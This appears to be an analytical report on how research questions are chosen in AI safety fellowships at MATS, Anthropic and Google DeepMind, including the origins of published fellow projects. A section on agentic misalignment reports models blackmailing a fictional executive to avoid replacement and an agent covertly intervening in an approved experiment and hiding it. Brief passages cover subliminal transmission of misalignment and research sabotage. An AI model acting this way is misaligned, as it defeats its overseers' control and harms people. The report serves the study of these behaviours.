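| Anthropic and OpenAI | Dozens of researchers from several organisations | Yes | Not stated; fellows give preferences | Summer 2026 |
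| Google DeepMind, joint | Mentors, in a shared list | Not mentioned | Mentors, using fellows' rankings | Autumn 2026 |
| David Lindner (Google DeepMind) | Mentors, in a list | They should not expect to, but may revise listed projects | Not stated; selection is joint with other mentors | Autumn 2026 |
| Roland Zimmermann (Google DeepMind) | Mentors, in a list | They should not expect to | Fellows choose and form teams | Undated |
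| Mary Phuong (Google DeepMind) | Mentor, about five projects | Yes, if promising | Fellows decide | Undated |
| Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Winter 2027 |
| Arthur Conmy (Anthropic) | Mentor and fellow talk through ideas | Not stated | Not stated | Summer 2026 |
| Redwood Research (non-lab) | Mentors | Yes, by pitching | Mentors | Autumn 2026 |
| ARC (non-lab) | Mentor, in discussion | Their preferences count | Mentor and fellow together | Summer 2026 |
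| Abram Demski (non-lab) | Mentor and fellow, in discussion | Their interests count | Mentor and fellow together | Summer 2026 |

In this sample, a mentor's type of research predicts how projects are chosen better than the mentor's employer does. Redwood and most of the lab mentors run experiments on AI models, often in teams with shared code, and they tend to prepare projects in advance. ARC and Demski work on theory, where a project can begin with a conversation and one person can pursue it alone. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of research type from that of employer, because all the lab-led streams in the table are empirical. It also covers only a small part of MATS.

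Lab-led streams may still have more influence over fellows' questions because they are larger. When a lab's mentors pool their projects, colleagues from one company decide what a large group of fellows can choose from, whereas Demski sets the boundaries for a few people who came to work on his ideas.

### What a ranking can achieve

An invented example shows how much of the choice a ranking gives fellows. Suppose Rosa, Samir and Ines join a stream with four projects, A to D, and one place on each. Each fellow ranks the projects, and the mentors give 4 points to a first choice, 3 to a second, 2 to a third and 1 to a last.

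| Fellow | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C | D |
| Samir | A | C | B | D |
| Ines | B | A | D | C |

The mentors' best assignment gives A to Rosa, C to Samir and B to Ines, for a total of 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points. A total of 12 would require giving all three their first choice, which is impossible because Rosa and Samir both rank A first. If Samir got A instead, the highest possible total would be 10, with C for Rosa and B for Ines.

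Other reasonable methods give different results. If the fellows picked in turn, with Samir first, Rosa second and Ines last, Samir would take A and Rosa would take B. Ines would choose between C and D, and the total would fall to 9. If the mentor of project A had asked for Samir, Rosa would get her third choice even though nobody objected to her.

Now suppose each project needs a team of two or three fellows. The three fellows must then work together, and the best option is to put them all on A, for 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 points. The score is the same as before, but one project gets done instead of three.

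The labs' assignment methods are not public. Google DeepMind's aim of satisfying everyone's preferences as far as possible sounds similar to the points system, but its mentors haven't said how they weigh one fellow's second choice against another's third, or how much a preferred teammate matters. Even less detail is public about Anthropic's stream. Either lab might use a program, or a few mentors might work out the assignments by hand from the forms.

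Suppose all three fellows would most like to study a fifth question, E, which no mentor has listed. The form has no space for it. The mentors see 11 points out of 12, with two fellows on their first choice, and reasonably conclude that the matching went well. A better algorithm couldn't have helped, because no assignment of the listed questions could score higher than 11.

Adding E to the list would help Samir. With five projects, one place on each and scores from 5 to 1, the mentors could give him E and leave Rosa on A and Ines on B. No one would then work on C. This assignment would score 13 points out of 15, as would giving E to Rosa and A to Samir. In this case, which projects the mentors listed mattered more than how carefully they matched people to them.

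In the Anthropic stream, Rosa could at least pitch E at the start and hope a mentor took it up. In Lindner's stream, she would have known before applying not to count on that. Any stream could find out how often this happens by asking fellows on its form which question they would have chosen without the list.

### Applying with one's own proposal

For a time, someone in Rosa's position could also apply to MATS with their own research proposal, through a more selective route for outstanding applicants. MATS didn't explain who would supervise them, and it doesn't appear to have published how many it admitted.

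This route appears to have closed. Under the winter 2027 rules, every applicant must persuade a stream's mentors to accept them. In the Empirical track, applicants must also pass one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to any stream, so a good proposal isn't enough to get someone in. MATS doesn't seem to have announced the change, so it may still make exceptions.

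The nearest replacement is the MATS Residency, launched in August 2026 for experienced researchers. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS invites residents to pursue their own research agenda with a high degree of independence, and offers them $155,000 to $285,000 plus benefits and computing with no preset limit. Applicants submit a research plan, which the Residency's team reviews with input from advisers where appropriate, so they don't first need a mentor who wants to supervise that question.

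MATS says it is most excited about three areas: safe automation of alignment research, evaluations and related work on strategy and governance, and the safety of AI agents. It says these areas are not meant to limit proposals, but applicants who want a place have a reason to stay close to them, as they do with Nanda's list of problems.

The Residency is too small and too selective to replace the old route for most people who would have used it. It takes far fewer people in a year than the fellowship does in one summer. One of its three tracks excludes newcomers to research. Another accepts applicants without publications or experience in AI safety, but they need evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem by themselves. A newcomer with their own question would usually do better to look for a stream where fellows can pitch projects, such as Anthropic's or Redwood's. MATS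 expects the first residents to start in early 2027, and their projects will be the first indication of how far it will support agendas outside its three preferred areas.

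## How Anthropic sets the questions in its own fellowship

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic's researchers supply the project ideas. According to the company's page for its safety fellows (copy dated 21 November 2026), mentors pitch their ideas to fellows, who "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". Fellows answer their questions with experiments or data, and Anthropic expects those questions to be "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities".

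### What the procedure leaves to the fellow

Fellows can pick among the pitches and then change the project they pick, and the power to change it may matter more. Suppose Tom, a mentor, pitches a study of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests more often when they seem to be under test. Rosa, a fellow, picks it but would rather find out at what stage of training the difference appears. Tom agrees, and they write a paper that neither had planned. If Rosa instead wanted to study whether a government inspector could rely on such tests, Tom might think she had abandoned his project. Anthropic gives no rule for how far a fellow may change a pitch, or for who decides if the fellow and mentor disagree.

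The page also doesn't say whether fellows can bring a question that no mentor has pitched. In the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers lead, fellows may pitch their own projects, so some of the company's staff are willing to listen to such ideas. A persuasive fellow may be able to do the same in Anthropic's own programme, but an applicant can't count on it.

The order of the steps also affects how much choice a fellow has. Anthropic's job descriptions mention a "project selection & mentor matching process" but not which step comes first. The safety job description of January 2026 included a partial list of 15 potential mentors. If each of those 15 pitched two ideas to everyone, Rosa could choose among 30, but if Anthropic matched her with Tom first, she would choose between his two.

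The requirement to follow Anthropic's priorities probably rules out few of the projects mentors pitch, because mentors already work on those priorities and will mostly pitch ideas related to their own work. It would matter more for a fellow with an outside idea. Anthropic doesn't say who would judge whether the idea fitted, or whether a mentor's support would be enough.

Fellows' projects are original in that nobody has done them before, but the fellows don't necessarily think of them. Some descriptions of the programme suggest more freedom than this. In *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article for the technology jobs site Built In, Rumage (2026) writes that fellows get support to pursue original projects.

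### From a safety pilot to five workstreams

Anthropic launched its pilot in December 2024, according to Rumage, and limited it to AI safety. The announcement listed adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks), dangerous capability evaluations and scalable oversight as example research areas. Mentors were to lead the projects, and Anthropic wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a safety paper by the end of the program.

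Anthropic also argued in the announcement that developing safe AI requires a diversity of perspectives, and it welcomed people new to the subject. Newcomers who join projects led by the company's staff can bring a different perspective to the method or to interpreting the results. They have less chance to influence the choice of question, where a new perspective might change the most.

By January 2026 the programme had two four-month branches, and applicants could apply to only one. Anthropic kept the wording about mentors leading projects in its description of the safety branch. For the security branch, it recruited people to speed up the defensive use of AI, such as finding and fixing flaws in code. Anthropic's security job description gave the purpose as accelerating research on both security and safety.

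The larger expansion came in spring 2026. A copy of a job description dated 23 March covered only the safety and security programmes. By 11 April, Anthropic listed five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. It said it was extending the programme "across teams at Anthropic" because the safety fellowship had been a success. Anthropic later renamed the economics workstream "Economics & Policy" and placed it in the Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society.

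Anthropic also changed its general description of the programme. In January, it said the safety branch existed "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". Its April description of the reinforcement learning workstream gave the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent", without mentioning safety in that sentence. For the pilot, Anthropic had asked for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In April, it asked for people who wanted AI to be safe and beneficial for society as a whole, which would describe many more engineers.

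The table gives the main versions. Where the date is that of a copy, Anthropic may have introduced the wording earlier.

| Version | Fellows it covers | How it describes the choice of project |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, pilot announcement | 10 to 15 safety fellows, for six months | Matching with mentors, who lead projects in selected areas |
| January 2026, safety job description | Safety fellows, for four months | Matching with mentors, who lead projects in selected areas |
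| April 2026, reinforcement learning job description | One of five workstreams | Project selection and mentor matching |
| June 2026, reinforcement learning job description | One of five workstreams, with some projects now labelled "capabilities-focused" | Project selection and mentor matching |
| October 2026, job descriptions outside safety | Systems and reinforcement learning in one, economics and policy in another | Project selection and mentor matching |
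| November 2026, safety programme page | Safety fellows, including those in security | Mentors pitch, fellows choose and shape |

The first and last rows don't establish that safety fellows have gained more freedom. A mentor can pitch a project, let a fellow choose and shape it, and still lead it. The job descriptions and the programme page are also different kinds of document, so Anthropic may have described the same practice differently.

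The expansion to new kinds of fellow did not change the published list of research areas for safety fellows either. In its earlier call, for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic planned to cover AI security, mechanistic interpretability, model organisms, model welfare, control, robustness and scalable oversight. (Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. Model welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.) The November page has the same list.

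### Projects that make Claude more capable

Some of the new fellows work on making AI systems more capable rather than safer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it does well, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. An environment is a set of tasks with a way to score the attempts. Possible projects for reinforcement learning fellows include building environments that would improve Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in subjects the fellows know well. A chemist, for instance, might write hundreds of chemistry problems and a program that checks the answers.

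Besides capabilities work, the workstream's possible projects include environments for safety-related tasks, tools to improve training data, and research into how models generalise from what they have learned.

These projects were already in the April version. By 10 June, Anthropic had begun to call some of the fellowship's work "capabilities-focused projects". Anthropic probably made the change in May, since a copy of the security job description from 23 May opens its paragraph on applications with the same new wording. Constellation handled all the applications and supported the safety and security fellows during the programme, while Anthropic supported the capabilities fellows. Everyone applied through one portal, but Anthropic said it was working to separate the two kinds of application in future rounds.

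That separation has since happened, at least for the application form. The first sign is WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job board's copy of an Anthropic posting, dated 24 October 2026. The posting combines the two engineering workstreams, includes instructions to apply at the bottom of the page and doesn't mention Constellation. A copy from 1 December has the same arrangement. Economics and policy now has its own application too, which was still open for the January 2027 cohort in a copy dated 28 November. The workstreams themselves have survived the change, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), an engineering school's 1 September notice to its students, lists all five for that cohort.

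Separate forms give applicants more control over their research, since they now choose at least its general area when they apply. In the spring, Anthropic asked for preferences but considered each candidate for all five workstreams by default. Someone who hoped to study deception in AI models might have received an offer to build training environments. They could have refused, but a newcomer with one offer from a well-known lab might have accepted. Anthropic has not explained whether different staff assess the applications from each form or whether it still moves candidates between workstreams.

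A fellow's workstream is only a rough guide to whether their project concerned safety, because the workstreams overlap more than the forms suggest. Anthropic's safety page presents the blockchain project, in which AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws, as security research by fellows. The posting for machine-learning systems lists the same project as an example of engineering-heavy work and includes Alwin Peng, one of its mentors, as a potential mentor. According to Anthropic, systems fellows might also build infrastructure for other fellows' projects, which could be about safety.

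Anthropic reports more than 200 participants on its safety page but doesn't specify whether that includes people from the newer workstreams. The first cohort it recruited for all five workstreams was due to start on 20 July 2026. Figures for earlier cohorts cover safety and security fellows, but later figures may also include people who work on improving AI models.

### Taking direction in economics and policy

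Anthropic is most explicit about giving fellows direction in its economics and policy workstream. A copy of the posting dated 25 October 2026 suggests that the workstream would particularly suit people who are "able to take direction and contribute to team priorities" and don't need to pursue an agenda they have already settled on. Potential mentors include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and economist Peter McCrory, according to WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, The Anthropic Institute (Economics & Policy)*.

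The sample projects are broad. Fellows might measure how AI affects the labour market, or compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders in cybersecurity and biology. They might also look for early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A fellow on any of these projects would still have to decide what to measure, where to find the data and what would count as an answer. The fellow could take direction and still make most of those decisions.

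This line appears under a heading for criteria unique to the workstream, so it can't be taken to represent the whole programme. The postings for systems and reinforcement learning have no similar line under that heading, and they list the ability to balance exploration with careful engineering. The safety job description of January 2026 doesn't list taking direction either. A policy team may make this request because work that an AI company publishes on jobs or regulation is politically sensitive, but Anthropic gives no reason for it.

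Projects in all the workstreams are expected to follow Anthropic's research priorities. The postings also end with a standard passage from the company's job advertisements, which says that Anthropic works as one team on a few large research efforts and prefers these to "smaller and more specific puzzles". The passage describes the company, and fellows aren't employees, but mentors who work this way all year will probably pitch projects that contribute to a larger effort. So a safety fellow may get considerable direction too, even though the advertisement doesn't call for it.

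### Anthropic's list of recommended research

Anthropic's safety page refers applicants to the job description, the pilot announcement and *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* for a fuller idea of the company's interests. *Recommendations* is a long post by Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to prevent catastrophes from future AI systems. Team members each described open problems they thought important, and the team sorted the descriptions into categories. The latest studies it cites are from 2024, so the post probably dates from around the time of the pilot.

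The team calls the post a "tasting menu" and says the post is not a list of work that the team is doing, coordinating or supporting. It would like others to pursue many of the directions because it lacks the capacity to invest in them. An applicant could easily miss this, since the fellowship page presents the same post as a guide to the areas Anthropic is interested in.

The table compares the post with the areas that Anthropic names for its safety fellows.

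| Area | In the recommended directions? | Named for safety fellows? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Yes |
| AI control | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Briefly, with a referral to another team's blog | Yes |
| Measuring what models can do | Yes | In the pilot, but not in 2026 |
| Measuring how well aligned models are | Yes | Not as a separate area |
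| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | Yes | No |
| Risks from many interacting AI agents | Yes | No |
| Model organisms | Not as a separate area | Yes |
| AI security | Not as a separate area | Yes |
| Model welfare | No | Yes |

The two lists share a core of oversight, robustness and control, but each also emphasizes topics that the other doesn't, partly because the lists have different purposes. The post says little about mechanistic interpretability because Anthropic has a team for it with its own blog, but that team also gives the subject plenty of potential mentors. Conversely, the post recommends studying how groups of AI agents could fail even if each one is well aligned, perhaps with the help of game theory, but a fellow can work on this only if a mentor pitches it or accepts it as a change to another project.

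The pitches may still include areas that Anthropic doesn't name. Studies that measure a model's alignment, for example, could fit under model organisms or oversight. Some of the work on measuring capabilities seems to have moved to another workstream, since one sample project for economics and policy fellows is to measure how much better models perform with custom software around them.

The list also includes topics that the team thinks too few people study. One, described as important but underexplored, is whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reached its answer. Another is adaptive defences, which change in response to an attacker's behaviour. At least one fellow has worked on adaptive defences, developing a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic later made the method a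 key part of the safeguards on its own models. The topic was both a lab priority and less studied, but the fellow's work may be older than the list, so it doesn't show that the list influenced anyone's choice.

### Does publishing the list invite criticism?

Publishing the list lets outsiders disagree with specific choices. They can see, for instance, that the post starts by asking what research AI developers will find useful for making their future systems safe. That is a sensible question for a lab's safety team, because a safety technique that no developer adopts won't make any system safer. But starting there gives less weight to work that would mainly help regulators, courts or people who want to know whether a developer should build a system at all. The section on measuring capabilities is a partial exception, because Anthropic argues there that society needs experts to agree on what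 AI can do.

In the post, however, the team mainly invites people to work in the areas it describes, and doesn't ask readers whether it chose the right ones. It thanks two people for comments on a draft. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also appears on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forums popular with AI safety researchers, so many likely critics will at least see it.

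The form of the list makes it harder to criticize. The team gives reasons for each direction but doesn't rank the directions or explain what it left out. If a critic says a subject is missing, the team can fairly answer that it never claimed the list was complete. Without a ranking, a critic also can't argue that Anthropic has put one problem too far above another.

Publishing priorities may even reduce disagreement among the people best placed to voice it. Applicants have good reason to study the list and present themselves as keen on its topics, as applicants to Neel Nanda's MATS stream do with his list of problems. Someone who thinks the list is badly chosen may apply elsewhere or not say so in the interview.

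A list of the projects mentors pitched to each cohort, showing which ones fellows chose, would be more useful to critics. It would show where the company offered to spend its researchers' time and whether fellows kept passing over the same kinds of question. Some pitches might reveal unpublished work, but Anthropic could wait a year to publish the list and leave those pitches out. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any such list.

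### Google DeepMind's academic fellowships

By contrast, one kind of Google DeepMind fellowship funds postdoctoral researchers at universities and other institutions to work on AI or its use in science, and the company's senior researchers can mentor them. Google DeepMind's *Making AI more accessible for the next generation* says that the company "does not direct their research" and that fellows may pursue any direction they wish.

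So a frontier lab can provide money and mentors without requiring projects to match its priorities. Anthropic could in principle offer its safety fellows the same terms, but it set up its programme to make faster progress on its own safety priorities, and a fellow who spent four months on an unrelated question would not help with that. Google DeepMind, by contrast, presents its academic fellowships as a way to help researchers towards full academic posts, and having their own research agenda is an advantage in getting one.

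Google DeepMind's fellows have a PhD by the time they start and have usually spent years learning to choose research problems. Anthropic accepts people without a PhD, publications or machine learning experience, so David Lindner's argument for giving his MATS fellows a ready-made list applies to many of them. His argument is weaker for the experienced researchers who also join, but Anthropic doesn't mention different rules for them.

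Google DeepMind's promise is also only a rule, and practice may differ. A postdoc who hopes for a job at the company, or just for a mentor's full attention, may choose questions that suit the mentor without being told to. But the postdoc doesn't need the company to approve the question, whereas an Anthropic fellow needs an Anthropic mentor who wants to supervise it.

The contrast doesn't show that Google DeepMind gives early-career researchers more freedom in general. Lindner, who works there, tells his MATS fellows not to expect to pursue their own ideas, which is stricter than anything on Anthropic's page. Google DeepMind leaves the question entirely to the researcher in one programme and fixes the options in another, probably because the first supports independent academics and the second trains people on projects that its staff have to supervise every week.

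## Who had the idea in published projects, and who steered them

After a fellow has a project, someone still has to decide which experiments to run, what to do when one fails, and whether to change the question. A fellow who had little say in the assignment may gain influence at this stage, or the mentor may keep these decisions too. The resulting paper sometimes contains clues about where its question came from.

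### Who decides during a project

In the Anthropic stream at MATS, each project's primary mentor is "the main decision-maker on key milestones". MATS doesn't define the milestones, but they probably include settling the final research question and deciding when the results are ready to publish. Fellows meet their mentors and collaborators once a week, and some teams also meet daily without the mentors. Co-mentors give feedback, and some are as involved as the primary mentor.

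This leaves fellows with more influence than the rule suggests. Suppose Rosa works 40 hours a week on Tom's project and spends one of them with him. In the other 39, she decides which tests to run and which odd results to follow up. By their next meeting, she may have dropped two lines of work that Tom never heard about, and he can only choose among the ones she shows him. But she still needs his agreement to replace his question with a different one.

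One Google DeepMind mentor in MATS's autumn 2026 list, very likely Mary Phuong, gives fellows more authority. She describes herself as hands-off, expects fellows to own the project fully, and wants her suggestions about experiments and methods treated as "advice, not orders". But fellows share some of that authority with their team. On her own MATS page, Phuong says she looks for people who can disagree respectfully and will commit to the team's direction.

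Another mentor in the list, whose rules match those of Phuong's colleague David Lindner, keeps a tighter schedule. He divides the 12 weeks into fast research sprints with regular deadlines, and meets fellows weekly to discuss the project's direction and set the next week's priorities. A fellow who wanted to spend two weeks on an unexpected result would have to fit that work around the next deadline or persuade him to move the deadline.

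None of these mentors explains what happens if a fellow and a mentor disagree and neither gives way. Phuong's fellows may decline her advice, but they need a mentor's endorsement to enter the extension phase, so many will probably hesitate to decline it often.

### The research plan and the extension phase

According to the MATS guide for summer 2026 applicants (MATS, 2026), fellows work on a research plan during the main phase and gradually sharpen their questions and methods. They have a mentor and usually a project before they write the plan, so it helps them improve a question more than find a new one.

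The plan also involves people outside the stream. MATS's research managers comment on plans and help with stalled projects, and the plan has traditionally counted in the blind review for the extension. A lab mentor can support a research question but can't guarantee that MATS will fund more work on it.

The best evidence on whether fellows gain the autonomy MATS expects in the extension comes from the cohort that began the extension in April 2024. Of 50 applicants, 36 got in. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from one of two grantmakers, so an outside funder could also stop a project. MATS now provides the funding.

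Those fellows did report more autonomy. Their mentors met them less often, and they had fewer events and commitments. Sara Price, who now leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors in its MATS stream, thought the extension was the most valuable part of the programme. The extension gave her more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

But almost all the fellows had applied to continue research they had already started. They described the main phase as a time for taking in ideas and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. They gained independence mainly in how to pursue a question, after they and their mentors had settled on it. Some, like Price, explored more widely, but only 16 fellows answered the survey at the end of the extension and 18 took part in the follow-up, so it's hard to know how common that was.

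Fellows in the Anthropic stream may also stay closer to their mentors than the general rule implies. According to MATS, they often receive funding and continued mentorship after the programme to finish their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper. This keeps the person who pitched the project involved until publication.

### Grading the origin of a question

The origin of each research question below is "stated" if an author or mentor says who proposed the question. It is "inferred" if the project clearly continues earlier work by the mentor or the fellow, which makes one source more likely but doesn't prove it. Otherwise it is "unknown". Author order doesn't count as evidence.

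### Projects that build on earlier work

Circuit tracing has the best-documented background. Researchers break a language model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one recognisable concept. They then draw a graph, called a circuit, of how the features influence one another and the model's answer. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built free software that draws these graphs for openly available models.

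Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the *circuit-tracer* software by asking a small Google model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software's graph included features for Texas, which the question never mentioned. When the team suppressed those features and strengthened the ones for California, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Researchers had already found the same intermediate step in other models, so the test showed that people outside the lab could now reproduce such results. The software handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools.

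The method came from the mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had co-written the study that introduced it. When the fellows began, nobody had published a version that outsiders could run. Anthropic also wanted others to use the method. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, recalls that the company spent significant time helping other interpretability groups, including his own, implement it properly.

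Yet Hanna was already building this sort of tool. *Towards a new paradigm for interpretability*, his proposal for a Google PhD fellowship, describes a library he had written for an older type of circuit, which identifies the parts of a model that perform a task but not the concepts they represent. He had also used the newer type to study how models read ambiguous sentences. He would have been an excellent match for a mentor who wanted someone to turn the method into public software, but he could just as easily have suggested the project himself.

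The proposal doesn't settle which of these happened, because Hanna wrote it after the collaboration had begun, and people who apply for funding have good reason to present all their work as one coherent plan. The proposal is better evidence about who steered the project. Hanna planned to connect the software to NNsight, which lets researchers run experiments on remote computers, and to Neuronpedia, a website for people who don't program. Decode Research, a partner organisation, built the Neuronpedia connection. The software also gained a version that works with NNsight, but the team had not yet connected that version to the remote computers when the paper appeared. Hanna also proposed to create a standard test of whether circuits are correct as part of his PhD.

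Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the project, credits fellowship participants with leading it and names Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. In its call for the pilot cohort, Anthropic had said that mentors would lead the projects. The company may have used "lead" to mean choosing the direction in one case and doing the daily work in the other, or this team may have been an exception. Either way, leading a project is different from proposing it. The project's origin can only be inferred, since the method came from the mentors but there is no evidence about who first suggested the software.

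The project behind *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) has a weaker link to earlier work. The team looked for places where model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their AI models should behave, contradict themselves or give too little guidance. Jifan Zhang was the Anthropic fellow on the team, and his co-authors worked at Anthropic, Constellation and Thinking Machines Lab.

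The team had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one request, a user wants a short text for a board meeting saying that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. A model that complies will please the user but may mislead the board. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

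The team calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If six models scored 6 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be about 2, above the team's threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Disagreement between models was a useful warning sign. The team used AI judges to check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which it chose because no other company had published one as detailed. All five models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of the strong-disagreement requests exposed conflicting rules, such as assuming the user has good intentions while avoiding information that could cause harm. The judges often disagreed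 about whether an answer complied, so the percentages are approximate.

The values came from a list of 3,307 that researchers had found in real conversations with Claude. Esin Durmus, an Anthropic researcher and one of Zhang's co-authors, had helped compile it. She had also worked on a project that asked roughly 1,000 members of the public which principles an AI model should follow. Another co-author, John Schulman, had worked on turning behavioural rules into training signals. Zhang and colleagues thank Anthropic's societal impacts team for discussions "instrumental" to the work.

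This evidence suggests that the research area came from people around Zhang, but it doesn't show who thought of using disagreement to find faults in a specification. The list of values was public, so Zhang could have found it and brought the idea to Durmus. The team also relates its measure to a technique from the 1990s in which several models vote and researchers examine the cases where they disagree. Anyone with a background in machine learning might have made that connection.

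### Agentic misalignment and its sequel

The best-known project by Anthropic fellows studied agentic misalignment, and its origin is one of the hardest to trace. Agentic misalignment means that an AI agent deliberately takes harmful actions to protect itself or to pursue a goal its operator doesn't share. The researchers placed 16 models in fictional companies and let them read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair.

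In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, when the models had a goal that conflicted with the company's and were threatened with replacement. With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed him. The researchers deliberately made alternatives look hopeless, for instance by implying that the chief executive was unreachable, so the rates don't predict how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

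*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, gives some evidence about who steered the experiment. It quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, on "iterating hundreds of prompts" to get Claude to commit blackmail. Lynch was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other company's leading model. The team also shaped the findings by refining the prompts on two Claude models and not looking for scenarios that would cause problems only in other companies' models.

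The origin of the idea is unknown. Anthropic had already mentioned the blackmail in the safety document it published with Claude 4. Its staff may have noticed the behaviour while testing the model and asked fellows to investigate, or the fellows' experiments may have come first and supplied the material for that document. In its summary, Anthropic credits fellows with exploring the problem, which fits both accounts.

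The origin of the sequel is easier to infer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* as a follow-up to the earlier work. Lynch, who did his part through the Anthropic Fellows Program, was therefore extending research he had already helped carry out. A new fellow who receives a project from a mentor is in a very different position, even if both fellows' papers continue a line of work the lab supports.

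One reason for the sequel may be that the old test no longer revealed much about Anthropic's newer models. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. Lynch and colleagues looked for new problems in at least 14 models from six companies. They imagined situations where a failure would do harm, turned them into simulations with Petri, an automated testing tool, and read the transcripts. Anthropic lists Petri among its fellows' published work, so one fellow's project can supply the method for another's.

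In one scenario, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its human colleagues had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in a single run. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, partly because they developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

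The team searched broadly and wrote about the four kinds of failure for which it found convincing examples, rather than starting with a narrow question such as whether Gemini would sabotage an experiment. In this type of project, whoever decides which transcripts to examine closely has a large part in choosing the question, perhaps months after the research began.

### Projects with little evidence of origin

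Subliminal learning, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, is another well-known result from the Anthropic programme. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, and it began to prefer owls too. By Anthropic's account, misalignment can spread in the same way, even after researchers rigorously filter the data, but only if the teacher and student share a base model.

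Anthropic credits fellows with studying this effect but doesn't say who first suspected it, so the origin of the idea is unknown. A company that trains new models on the output of older ones would want to know about the effect, but a fellow could just as well have recognised the danger.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is about how using AI affects the way people learn skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), among other work on AI and learning, already draws on it. Tamkin had previously co-written research on which economic tasks people perform with AI, cited in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). That subject is related, but it doesn't lead directly to the question of what people fail to learn when they give tasks to AI. It is also unknown who had the idea for this project.

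The MATS streams at Google DeepMind are even harder to trace, because their pages rarely connect a project to a paper. Phuong lists eight past projects that excited her and says some have become papers, but she doesn't name the papers. One project compared monitoring an AI agent's written reasoning with monitoring its actions. Another tested whether safeguards could stop an AI system from sabotaging research.

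Phuong normally offers fellows about five projects, so she probably proposed most of the eight. But she also accepts fellows' own proposals, and a mentor can be excited about someone else's idea. If her page named the papers and who suggested each one, it would provide the kind of evidence missing for every project here.

| Project | Earlier work it may build on | Origin of the question |
|---|---|---|
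| Circuit tracing | Mentors' published method; Hanna's own software for circuits | Inferred |
| Model specifications | Durmus's work on AI values; Schulman's on behavioural rules | Inferred for the area only |
| Agentic misalignment, first study | Possibly Anthropic's own tests of Claude 4 | Unknown |
| Agentic misalignment, 2026 sequel | The first study, which Lynch worked on | Inferred |
| Subliminal learning | None identified | Unknown |
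| AI and skill formation | Tamkin's work on AI and economic tasks | Unknown |
| Phuong's past MATS projects | Her own research on AI control | Unknown; papers not named |

No project in the table has a stated origin. This gives little reason for suspicion, since researchers seldom record who first suggested a study and may honestly remember it differently. An idea can also develop over several conversations. If one person mentions a puzzle, another suggests an experiment, and a third points out that the experiment would answer a better question, each could later claim part of the idea.

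The inferred cases also tend to favour mentors. A senior researcher has published so much that almost any project will resemble some of it, while a newcomer's earlier thinking may exist only in private notes. Circuit tracing looks like a shared project partly because Hanna had already published a good deal and written a public proposal. Without these, it would look like the mentors' idea alone.

### Changed and abandoned projects

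Fellows have written more about carrying out projects than about choosing them. Lynch writes about persisting with a method, and Hanna writes about plans for a tool. The clearest first-hand account of choosing a question is still by three fellows in John Wentworth's 2022 stream, who spent their first week finding one, but Wentworth doesn't work for a lab.

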